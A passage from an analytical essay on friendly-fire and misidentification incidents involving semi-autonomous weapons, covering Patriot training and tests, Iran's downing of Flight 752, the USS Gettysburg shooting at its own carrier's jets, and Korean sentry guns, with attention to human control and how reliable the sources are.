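Another proposal was to move the decision from the battery's truck, where two people ran the engagement, to a larger fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. The Army modelled it on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. More people and more data sources should make mistakes easier to spot, but on one such cruiser, the Vincennes, a room full of officers believed a shouted report that the displays contradicted. The centre also had to work quickly, since a battalion staff could contribute something in a minute but hardly anything in 10 seconds. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than 10 seconds, while the British board put it at about a minute, though they may have been counting from different moments.

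### Training and tests

In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the computer's labels. They mostly fitted this into existing courses without making them much longer.

Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school also tested a different kind of course on soldiers from an operational unit. Expert instructors used separate training equipment and had the soldiers repeat exercises designed to build particular skills. The trial went well, and units could obtain the equipment afterwards. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

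The first big test of the reforms came in 2006 with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), software the Army had developed partly to fix the problems of 2003. During the test, crews again fired on friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote that dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections, which can lead to such mistakes, were also "all-too-frequent". The software's part in this is hard to separate from the crews', because the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. According to Hawley, the Army mostly ignored the human problems when it requested the software's release.

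The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, raised similar complaints after a test of the next version, PDB-6.5, finding that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. After testing PDB-7 in 2012 and 2013, DOT&E again judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, and noted that the Army had moved many of the experienced operators to other units before the test. The transfers made it harder to judge the software from the results, but the test may have shown more realistically how a unit performs after losing its best people.

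The same office wanted Patriot tested in exercises with many types of aircraft, and with target launches the crew did not know about in advance. It also wanted a flight test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, to check the Army's computer models. The flight test recommendation was still open ten years after a Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. In the PDB-8 test, which ended that November, Patriot successfully engaged all five targets, but DOT&E again found the training inadequate. Another DOT&E summary mentions new problems in how the system and its operators worked together, with details in a classified report from April 2018. These findings support Hawley's view of the training, but they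 don't confirm that crews were still firing on friendly aircraft in tests after he wrote, since crews can be poorly prepared in other ways.

### Patriot in Ukraine

In early 2023 the US Army trained about 65 Ukrainian soldiers to use Patriot in roughly ten weeks. Many of them had already worked with other air defence systems. On 4 May, soon after the first batteries arrived, a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had advertised as unstoppable. The success is some evidence against Hawley's view that crews need years of preparation, but only for the part of the job that Patriot automates best.

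Patriot crews in Ukraine have also had fewer chances to hit friendly aircraft. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged, whereas Ukraine has had a much smaller air force and far more missiles to shoot at. Even at the 2003 error rate, a much smaller share of Patriot's shots would hit friendly aircraft, so a good record in Ukraine would not prove that the reforms had worked.

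The first F-16s reached Ukraine in the summer of 2024, and their pilots began hunting Russian cruise missiles in airspace that ground batteries were also defending. On 26 August one of the jets crashed during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksiy Mes. The Ukrainian military said it lost contact with him as he approached another target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said a Patriot had shot him down because units had failed to coordinate. Four days after the crash, President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk.

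The crash, the pilot's death and the dismissal are established, but the cause of the crash is not. Bezuhla cited her own information and published no radar data or other evidence that outsiders could check. The dismissal does not confirm her account, because a president can have many reasons to replace a commander. Even if she was right, the poor coordination she described could lead to a mistaken shot in either of Patriot's modes. Linking the loss to automation would require evidence of how the jet was labeled on the crew's screen and whether anyone approved the shot.

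### The jets lost in 2026

Patriot was used again in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which the US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* quotes sources who say that one of the pilots who ejected was shot down again over Iran about a month later.

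Later press reports said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. Early accounts had linked the losses to ground-based air defences, which seemed plausible because Kuwait has Patriot batteries, Iran was firing missiles, and Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If the later reports are right, blaming Patriot in March would have wrongly raised its confirmed total of friendly aircraft shot down from two to five.

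Even if a pilot fired the missile, a machine error could have contributed. At the ranges where fighters fire missiles, a pilot may see only a symbol on a radar display, whose identification depends on the same kind of IFF (identification friend or foe) query that Patriot uses. But someone in the cockpit still has to choose the target and fire, so these losses would not be a case of a weapon selecting its own targets. People also shot down friendly aircraft long before computers labelled tracks. Showing that automation makes this mistake more likely would require comparing how often crews make it with and without automation in similar conditions, and the public record doesn't allow that.

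On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026). This was the military's first public explanation, and it was preliminary (Pitas and Lang, 2026).

Central Command said that Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces, so crews may have been expecting more attacks, as they were in 1988 and 2003. But on this account no ground-based battery fired at the F-16. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly before it went down. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot chose the wrong aircraft or that a missile's seeker locked on to it after launch, and Central Command did not specify which in its statement.

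## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Nobody now disputes who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, although Iran denied it for three days. On the morning of 8 January 2020, a crew from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that defends Iran's political system, fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. The missiles came from a Russian-made Tor air defence vehicle, and its operator chose to fire them. By Iran's account he mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, partly because his display showed it coming from the wrong direction, and he fired without the permission he needed.

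Two governments have published most of the evidence, and each had something to gain from its version. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran published an interim report, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), and a final report in March 2021. Both concentrate on the missile operator. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) puts much more blame on his superiors. Canada lost 55 citizens and was preparing to demand compensation from Iran. Its forensic team could use classified intelligence but had no access to the missile crew or their vehicle's data recorders.

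### One vehicle and its crew

A Tor-M1, which NATO calls the SA-15, carries two radars and its missiles on one vehicle. Three or four people run it, including a commander, a system operator and a driver. It has a range of 12 to 16 km and can hit targets up to 6 km high.

The first radar sweeps the sky, and the computer marks an echo as a target if it meets set criteria. The second radar follows the chosen target. After launch, the vehicle steers the missile by radio until a fuse sets off the warhead near the target. The operator decides what the target is and whether to fire, so a Tor used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon.

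The Tor gives its operator little help in telling an airliner from a missile. According to experts consulted by the Government of Canada, the main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object only as an icon. Russian identification friend or foe (IFF) sets may also operate on a different radio band from civil transponders, and the team could not establish whether this vehicle had a working set. Tors also have a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although it was dark and the glow near the horizon could have interfered. For these reasons, armed forces usually link a Tor to a command post whose staff can see civilian air traffic.

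### The morning of 8 January

The Tor reached its position west of Tehran at around midnight. At about 2 a.m. Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to strike back, but it did not. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles.

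According to Iran's final report, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 and did not realign it with north afterwards. A Tor uses its own heading to convert radar detections into compass directions. If that heading is wrong, the system shows every object at the right distance but in the wrong direction. The interim report put the error at 107 degrees and the final report at 105.

With the interim figures, the airliner was at 143 degrees from the Tor, to the south-east, where the airport is. Adding 107 degrees moved it to 250 degrees, in the south-west, towards Iraq. Its course shifted by the same amount, from north-west to north-east, so an airliner leaving Tehran looked like something flying towards the city. (The interim report's text gives the false course as 52 degrees. The sum comes to 56, which is also the figure on the report's map, as Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence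 system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, noted.)

The flight took off at 6:12, nearly an hour late because the airline had to unload some baggage.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | Operator detects the airliner | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | Operator reports the target to his coordination centre, but the message does not get through | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | Operator fires the first missile | 43 |
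| 06:14:56 | First missile explodes near the aircraft | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | Operator fires the second missile | 73 |
| 06:15:22 | Last recorded contact between the vehicle and the second missile | 86 |
| 06:18:23 | Aircraft hits the ground | 267 |

The detection time comes from the interim report, as the final report gives only "about 06:14". The interim report also puts the call and the first launch two seconds later than the final report does, and allows an error of three seconds either way. The operator therefore had roughly 40 to 45 seconds between detecting the airliner and firing. Security camera footage independently supports the gap of about 30 seconds between the launches, but the times of the detection and the call come only from Iranian records.

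The rules required the operator to get a command from the coordination centre before firing, and to hold fire if he could not reach it. Nothing on the vehicle enforced these rules, and it needed only the operator's approval to launch. A lock that required the centre's consent would have stopped him, but it would also have left the crew defenceless whenever the link failed. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had also lacked a proper link to its headquarters, but its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence.

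The operator fired a second missile because the target was still flying. Iran's final report attributes the crash to the explosion of the first missile, according to AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*. Investigators could not determine what damage the second missile did. The pilots survived the first explosion and tried to control the aircraft, which turned right, caught fire and crashed about three and a half minutes after the hit.

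### The ten-second claim

On 11 January, Hajizadeh told reporters that the operator had "10 seconds to decide" whether to shoot. He said the operator had tried to reach his superiors but that the communications system had failed, perhaps because of jamming or congestion.

Iran's own reports later contradicted Hajizadeh's ten-second figure. The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the airliner and 20 seconds after trying to call. On a generous reading, Hajizadeh meant the time left after the operator had given up on a reply. If the operator waited ten seconds for an answer, he fired about ten seconds later. But the time he took to fire doesn't show how much time he had.

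A rough calculation suggests that the operator could have waited. If the missile averaged 600 metres a second and the airliner was flying towards the Tor at 140 metres a second, a normal speed for a jet at that stage of its climb, the airliner would have been a little over 12 km away at launch and about 10 km away when the missile met it. If an intercept at 5 km would still have been useful, the operator could have held fire for another 45 seconds or so. Even against a real cruise missile at the same distance, flying at 250 metres a second, he could have waited about 20 seconds more. These figures are guesses, and he would have had less time if he thought the missile was aimed at something in front of him, but they give little support for a ten-second limit.

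Missile experts told the Government of Canada that even after firing, the operator could probably have made a missile miss by cutting off its guidance at any point before it reached the target. By that measure, he had about 60 seconds to decide before the first missile exploded.

More time would have helped only if he had used it to check something that the heading error did not affect, such as height or speed. An airliner leaving an airport climbs steadily, whereas a cruise missile usually flies low and level, so the longer he watched, the less the track should have looked like an attack. It is uncertain how clearly he could see this, because the Canadian team did not know how the vehicle displayed altitude. He could also have tried again to reach the Air Defense Coordination Center, which had approved the flight's departure about 20 minutes earlier. Binnie suggests that the centre might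 have spotted the mistake if the call had got through.

Bode and Watts count this shootdown among their examples of weakened human control. They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system works, know what is going on around them, and be able to question the machine's output. The Tor operator plainly did not know what was going on around him. But the Tor fits their wider argument less well than Patriot does, because by Iran's account the operator himself classified the airliner as a threat, whereas on Patriot the computer had supplied the false label. The Tor's display was misleading because someone had not set it up properly, and the operator then had considerable freedom to act on it.

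### Canada's objections

The Government of Canada accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and it found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It objected mainly to the idea that his actions explained the shootdown. It argued that his immediate superiors should have noticed an error as large as 105 degrees long before Flight 752 took off.

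The team doubted that a 100-metre move could have caused the error. The vehicle would have driven that far under its own power, and systems like the Tor do not normally need realignment after such a move. They can lose their orientation when a crew switches them off and moves them by trailer. If that happened here, the error could date from the Tor's arrival at midnight, which would have given the crew and their superiors six hours to notice it instead of 80 minutes.

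Iran also says that the Tor was on standby from the move until 6:07. The Canadian team doubted that a crew on the highest alert would have left it on standby, and concluded that it was probably operating the whole time. Four airliners left the airport on similar paths between 5:00 and 5:39. If the operator had followed the rules, he would have asked his superiors about them, and they would have had several chances to notice that the directions he gave for them were wrong.

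This is plausible, but much of it is inference. The published report contains no record of such a conversation, and outsiders can't check the classified material behind it. Iran's version also better explains why the operator did not fire at any of the earlier flights. If standby meant that the radar was off, as it typically does, Flight 752 was the first departure he could have seen. Under Canada's version, his superiors must have cleared four aircraft that appeared on the wrong side of his screen, and nobody asked why they appeared there. That could have happened on a busy night. The vehicle's recordings would settle the question, but Iran has not released them.

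The coordination centre's recordings do not contain the failed call, and the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator ever made it. The team found no sign of jamming and thought an overloaded network was more likely. But an overload should have affected other Tor crews too, and Iran has not said that it did. Iran also has not explained what the rest of the operator's crew were doing. The team had some information that the operator might have been a Tor instructor. If so, inexperience, which Hawley blamed for many of Patriot's problems, would not explain much here.

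Iran's investigators treated the military's actions, apart from the operator's, as outside their remit. Annex 13, the international rules for investigating air accidents, put the country whose forces had fired the missiles in charge of the inquiry. After six and a half years of lobbying, the victims' families have said that the rules will change, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانواده‌های جان‌باختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بین‌المللی انجامید*.

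### Why the airspace was open

Nine airliners had left the airport that day before Flight 752, eight of them after Iran attacked the bases in Iraq. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying an aircraft there as "low". It rated the risk as "high" on four air routes in western Iran and "very high" along the Iraqi border, reasoning that controllers would have too little time to clear aircraft from the path of an American strike. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 5:15, three hours after Iran launched its missiles at the bases.

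Iran's one precaution for departures from Tehran was to require, from about 4:00, that the military approve each flight before it started its engines. Flight 752 got its approval at 5:55. This could protect the airliner only if the missile crews knew about the approval or asked before they fired. Iran has not shown that anyone told the Tor's operator, and his question never arrived because communications failed.

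The Government of Canada reasonably called the risk assessment severely flawed. Iran had put missile crews, who expected an attack, beside a working international airport and did not warn the airlines. The US aviation authority banned American carriers from Iranian airspace at 3:40, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

Iran's reasons for keeping its airspace open are less clear. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif said later that month that the decision had been both technical and political. Closing the airspace before the attack might have warned the Americans, but that reason no longer applied once the missiles had landed. Some have suggested that Iran feared a run on its currency, but the Canadian team could not determine whether economic worries played a part. Closing the airspace would have done more than giving the operator extra seconds, because it would have protected the airliner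 even with the Tor pointing the wrong way, the network down and the operator convinced that he was under attack.

### Mistake or intent

In May 2021 a judge in Ontario ruled that the attack had been intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, and the judge had to decide only what was more likely than not. A month later the Canadian forensic team, which had seen classified intelligence, reported no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. TribLive reported that Agnes Callamard, a United Nations special rapporteur, had also found no concrete evidence of intent after a six-month inquiry, although she called the series of alleged mistakes "unreasonable". The operator meant to destroy the target on his screen, but the evidence that he knew it was an airliner is weak.

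An Iranian military court sentenced the Tor's commander to 13 years in prison in 2023, and nine other people to between one and three years. The verdict was consistent with the official account that the commander had fired without permission.

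## The cruiser Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second missed by about 30 metres. Nobody died. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

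Like the Tor operator outside Tehran, the cruiser's captain believed he was looking at cruise missiles. The Tor operator could not reach his superiors, but the Gettysburg was running air defence for the whole carrier group and could talk to every ship in it. Several people in that group had good evidence that the jets were friendly.

The Navy released its investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, on 4 December 2025. The report runs to 152 pages, and censors removed many of its conclusions, according to Air Force Times. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, had published his own account months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, relying on unnamed sources. The Navy later confirmed much of what he wrote about faulty software, but his details about individual operators still depend on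 those sources.

### Two shots in about a minute

The Truman's carrier group had just carried out its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to an official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming weapons.

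The jet that the Gettysburg destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone they had also been looking for. The missile reached the top of its climb and then turned towards them. The pilot ejected and heard it explode while he was hanging from his parachute.

About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18, which had just taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. They sent several mayday calls and lit the afterburners, with a hand on the ejection handle. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the sea. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that someone on the ship aborted it, but what the aircrew saw is equally consistent with an ordinary miss.

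The public learned about the three jets one at a time. In its first statement, as Fortune (2024) reported it, US Central Command mentioned only the jet that the cruiser hit. An unnamed source then told Fox News that there had been two, according to The Maritime Executive. The third became public with the investigation. Meanwhile, aviators had shared their accounts with squadron mates, and somebody posted the accounts on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be working to prevent a repeat. If both missiles had missed, outsiders might never have heard of the incident.

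### How friendly jets came to look like missiles

The Gettysburg had at least six ways to learn that the jets were friendly. The table combines the Navy's findings with Eyer's account, which is the source for the state of the sensor-sharing network.

| Source of information | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | An encrypted reply, called Mode 5, that only friendly aircraft can send | Old replies stayed on the screen, some Mode 5 replies never appeared, and others did not match up with shared tracks |
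| Link 16, the data link | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | It failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. and had been unreliable for weeks |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, the sensor-sharing network | One track built from the radars of several ships and aircraft | It was down, and the ship had not reported this |
| The cruiser's own radar | A continuous track of each jet | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
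| The E-2D Hawkeye radar plane | A view from above | Its radar had a fault |
| The flight plan | When to expect the jets back | The cruiser had no part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand the timing |

The Link 16 outage is the easiest of these to overrate. The cruiser fired between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time, or about 2:25 a.m. in Yemen. If the reported outage times are also in universal time, the link had been back for more than two hours. But investigators still listed a problem with the jets' position reports among the ship's defects, so the link had not fully recovered. They also found an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. A link that seems to work but drops some aircraft is more dangerous than one that has plainly failed, because operators get no warning and may take a missing report as a sign that the aircraft isn't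 friendly.

IFF misled the crew in the same way, and a change of watch made this worse. A new shift took over the control room while the jets were returning, and nobody told them that the IFF system was faulty, according to The Washington Times. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. Eyer says the ships were in effect "weapons free", so a broken IFF set could make a friendly jet a permitted target.

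The crew also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. This was probably the most damaging mistake of the night, because it left them little reason to consider that an unknown object heading for the carrier might be a returning jet. A short call to the carrier could have corrected the mistake, even without IFF or the data link.

### One program behind several checks

The Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a major modernisation, which included its air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, with problems in identification, tracking and weapons coordination.

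Eyer traces much of this to the Aegis program that combines tracks with other information. He says the Navy rushed the program onto the ship without disclosing its faults. Three kinds of message kept getting stuck in it: Mode 5 replies, the position reports that jets send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar signals.

These look like three separate checks. If each missed a friendly jet one time in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss it only once in a thousand times. If they all pass through one program that loses messages one time in ten, they can all miss the jet one time in ten. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

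Aegis also has an automatic safeguard that, according to Eyer, sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and blocks the launch if the target gives a valid reply. The safeguard relies on the same IFF equipment, so it could not stop the shots if the replies were getting lost. A missing IFF reply had also contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003.

In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior Navy officer largely agreed with Eyer about the software and said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on the cruiser. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) says no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but it also lists faults in the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar. The inconsistency may come from U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release,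 *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), which blames training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the equipment.

Eyer overstates his case when he calls the engagement inevitable, because he also writes that the crew might have avoided it by following their own procedures, and he describes people who could have stopped it.

### Who decided, and how long he had

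The captain, Justin Hodges, approved both shots, so Aegis was not firing by itself. The Maritime Executive says that crews in the Red Sea have seconds to decide about an anti-ship missile. That is true of many such attacks, but no published account gives the number of seconds Hodges had in this one.

The decision-window formula gives a rough estimate of how much the helicopter landing may have shortened the captain's time to decide. The crew restored full radar coverage only shortly before the shots, so the jets may have reappeared at close range as if they were new objects. The estimate assumes they reappeared at 20 km and keeps the other figures from the earlier example: a latest useful intercept at 9 km, 10 seconds to classify the object and 15 for the interceptor's flight. Against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the captain would have had about 12 seconds, compared with 35 if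 the radar had picked it up at 27 km. But a jet slowing down to land might be doing 130 metres a second, which would have given him about a minute.

These distances and speeds are guesses, but they show why it matters to distinguish the time a captain believes he has from the time he actually has. A captain who believes he has 12 seconds will act on that belief, even if the object's real speed gives him 60. Checking the speed might have revealed both that he had more time and that the object was not a missile.

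Investigators concluded that watch teams across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. In Eyer's account, at least one operator on the cruiser received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar coverage. When the jet reappeared, it was labelled "Vampire", meaning an incoming missile, and that operator did not object. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Neither told the captain out loud. On the carrier, at least one person said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

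On the Vincennes, a petty officer shouted a false report over the voice circuit until the captain believed it. People on the Gettysburg who had correct information pressed a button, reported it once or kept quiet. In both control rooms, the captain's beliefs seem to have depended a good deal on who spoke up and how insistently.

### Five minutes without an order

The carrier group operates under what the Navy calls "command by negation". Subordinate commanders, such as the cruiser's captain, may act without asking permission, but the admiral or the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for him, can overrule them.

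At 11:25 the group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on something the group had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire.

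The investigation only partly explains this. People were unsure what the cruiser was shooting at and, according to Business Insider, whether the Houthi attack had ended. An officer who wrongly ordered a cease-fire during a real attack might lose a ship. Communication within the group was also poor and informal. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so some people evidently made such calls, but the officer responsible for giving the order did not give it.

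Most of those five minutes came after both launches. The battle watch captain or the admiral would have had to act within about a minute of the first shot to prevent the cruiser from firing on the second jet. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral should have done so. That is a demanding standard, because he first had to realise that the target was friendly. The rest of the delay is harder to excuse, because the cruiser had already targeted a third jet and nobody above its captain had told him to stop. None of the published accounts explains why he didn't fire at it.

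### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators' main finding was that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited what he could do.

They did not excuse Hodges because of the faulty equipment. They reasoned, as The War Zone quotes them, that he could have understood the defects and the weaknesses of his watch teams and allowed for both. This is partly fair for the IFF system. Several crew members told investigators that it failed often, and a captain with an unreliable IFF set should be slow to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. But if Eyer is right, nobody had told the crew about the faults in the ship's software, and Hodges could hardly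 allow for those. The watch on duty did not even know that IFF was down that night.

A phone call Hodges made earlier that night counts against him more than the equipment does. He called his superiors because he was surprised that they were giving some of the strike jets a new defensive task. He therefore knew that the flying had departed from the plan, which was a good reason to ask whether everyone was back before firing at something approaching the carrier.

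The lack of joint training was mostly beyond his control. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser had spent seven days with the carrier group. A planned ten-day exercise with the whole group was cut to two because there were too few refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One official in the group told investigators that they never had the chance to learn what did not work and try something else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff accepted some of the blame when he signed off on the report, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk". Eyer says the cruiser had performed so poorly in training that it would once have been denied certification, and that the Navy certified it anyway because it had too few ships like it.

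The finding seems right about the decision but incomplete as an explanation. It is also much harsher than Admiral Crowe's verdict on the captain of the Vincennes, although Hodges's equipment gave him much worse information. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with boats, while the Gettysburg was supposed to be protecting the jets it shot at. Still, it is hard to see how the same standard could have produced both verdicts.

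Reports conflict on whether Hodges lost his job over the shootdown. Air Force Times and The War Zone both write that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, but any new Navy captain "relieves" the old one, even in a routine handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover on 30 January, nearly two years after he took command in February 2023. The Washington Times calls this a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him. In a press release covering both ships, U.S. Fleet Forces Command says the Truman's captain lost his post over a later collision but reports no such dismissal for Hodges. He most likely left on schedule, though he may still have been punished. A senior official said the Navy had taken action against the people involved and refused to publish the results.

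### The rest of the Red Sea campaign

The Gettysburg fired on friendly jets during one of the US Navy's heaviest periods of air defence since the Second World War. More than 30 Navy surface warships took part. The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown, according to a chart in the investigation. In one of the closest calls, the destroyer Gravely shot down a missile with its Phalanx gun.

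The chart counts attacks, not the weapons that American ships shot down. Some attacks missed, and a single attack can involve several weapons. If the ships fired at about 200 Houthi weapons, the Gettysburg's two wrong shots would be about 1% of the total, compared with 18% for Patriot in 2003. The share would be higher if they fired at fewer.

The Truman's group reported destroying two cruise missiles and two drones that night. For that night alone, the two friendly jets made up a third of the six targets it is known to have fired at, and half of the four it took for cruise missiles. One night is weak evidence about the whole campaign, but it shows how quickly the odds that a target is friendly can change when an attack is ending and the jets are coming home.

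A German warship made a similar mistake in February 2024, when it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea, Business Insider reports. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem it found on other ships. It started 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The software work should help most, provided the fixes also show operators when IFF or the data link is failing, because the Gettysburg's crew might have hesitated if they had known about the failures.

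Giving ships more time to practise together will be harder. A lack of refuelling ships cut the group's exercise from ten days to two, and new training courses alone will not fix that shortage. A senior official said the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The official would not promise that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

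## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Sentry guns are turrets that watch a strip of ground and shoot at people, whereas the weapons in the earlier cases fire at missiles, aircraft or boats. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found only three models, two South Korean and one Israeli. All three can pick out and follow a person without help. In nearly all publicly known use, an operator then decides whether to fire. But the maker of the Super aEgis II also designed it to fire by itself, and people have argued since 2007 about whether the SGR-A1 can do the same.

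### The SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 to replace soldiers on guard along the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip 250 km long and 4 km wide between North and South Korea. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the robot has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, which together can spot a person two miles (3.2 km) away by day and one mile (1.6 km) away at night. It can call out a warning, and its Daewoo K3 light machine gun has a range of 800 metres. A news report reposted as *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014) also lists a grenade launcher. In that report, the robot alerts a command centre, where an operator tries to identify the intruder over an audio and video link and can order the robot to fire if identification fails.

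These ranges give the operator far more time than a ship's crew gets. Someone starting 3.2 km away needs about 27 minutes to come within the gun's reach walking at 1.5 metres a second, or ten minutes running at 4 metres a second. At night these times fall to about nine minutes and a little over three. Hills, trees and fog would shorten them further, perhaps to seconds if someone steps out from cover. Even so, lack of time is a much weaker argument for automatic fire here than it is in missile defence. Velez-Green's case for automatic fire depends on harder situations, where a sniper might escape while an operator approves the shot, or waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who each watch several guns.

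### Can it fire by itself?

The clearest statement that the gun can fire on its own comes from *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) for the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote that either a soldier fires the gun manually or the robot fires it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". They cite no source for this and don't say that they saw the gun working.

Velez-Green also cites an interview from a year earlier, in which Myung Ho Yoo, the leader of Samsung's team, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to mean that the robot could make the decision. The word "should" is weak evidence for that, because an engineer could also use it to explain why the robot can't. The interview probably appeared in the institute's magazine, which published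 Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007). The article's abstract says the robot can fire its machine gun "if necessary", but not who decides when it is necessary.

Samsung's denials are just as old. In 2007 Popular Science reported the company's position that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green quotes both statements but argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. That is a fair reason to discount the denials, but not evidence that the mode existed. He also cites the BBC, NBC, The Atlantic and the roboticist Ronald Arkin in support of an automatic mode. He doesn't show that any of them had better information than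 the same few sentences from 2007 and 2008, and if they were repeating those, they add little.

Samsung Techwin's brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, may be a better guide, since a company has reason to advertise everything its weapon can do. The brochure advertises automatic tracking but offers the gun only as an optional extra for "remote operation", with an operator firing while a strike team is on its way. The company was also selling the system to airports and power plants, which are unlikely to want a gun that fires by itself. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against such weapons and had no motive to understate this one's autonomy, described it as firing "if a human grants the command".

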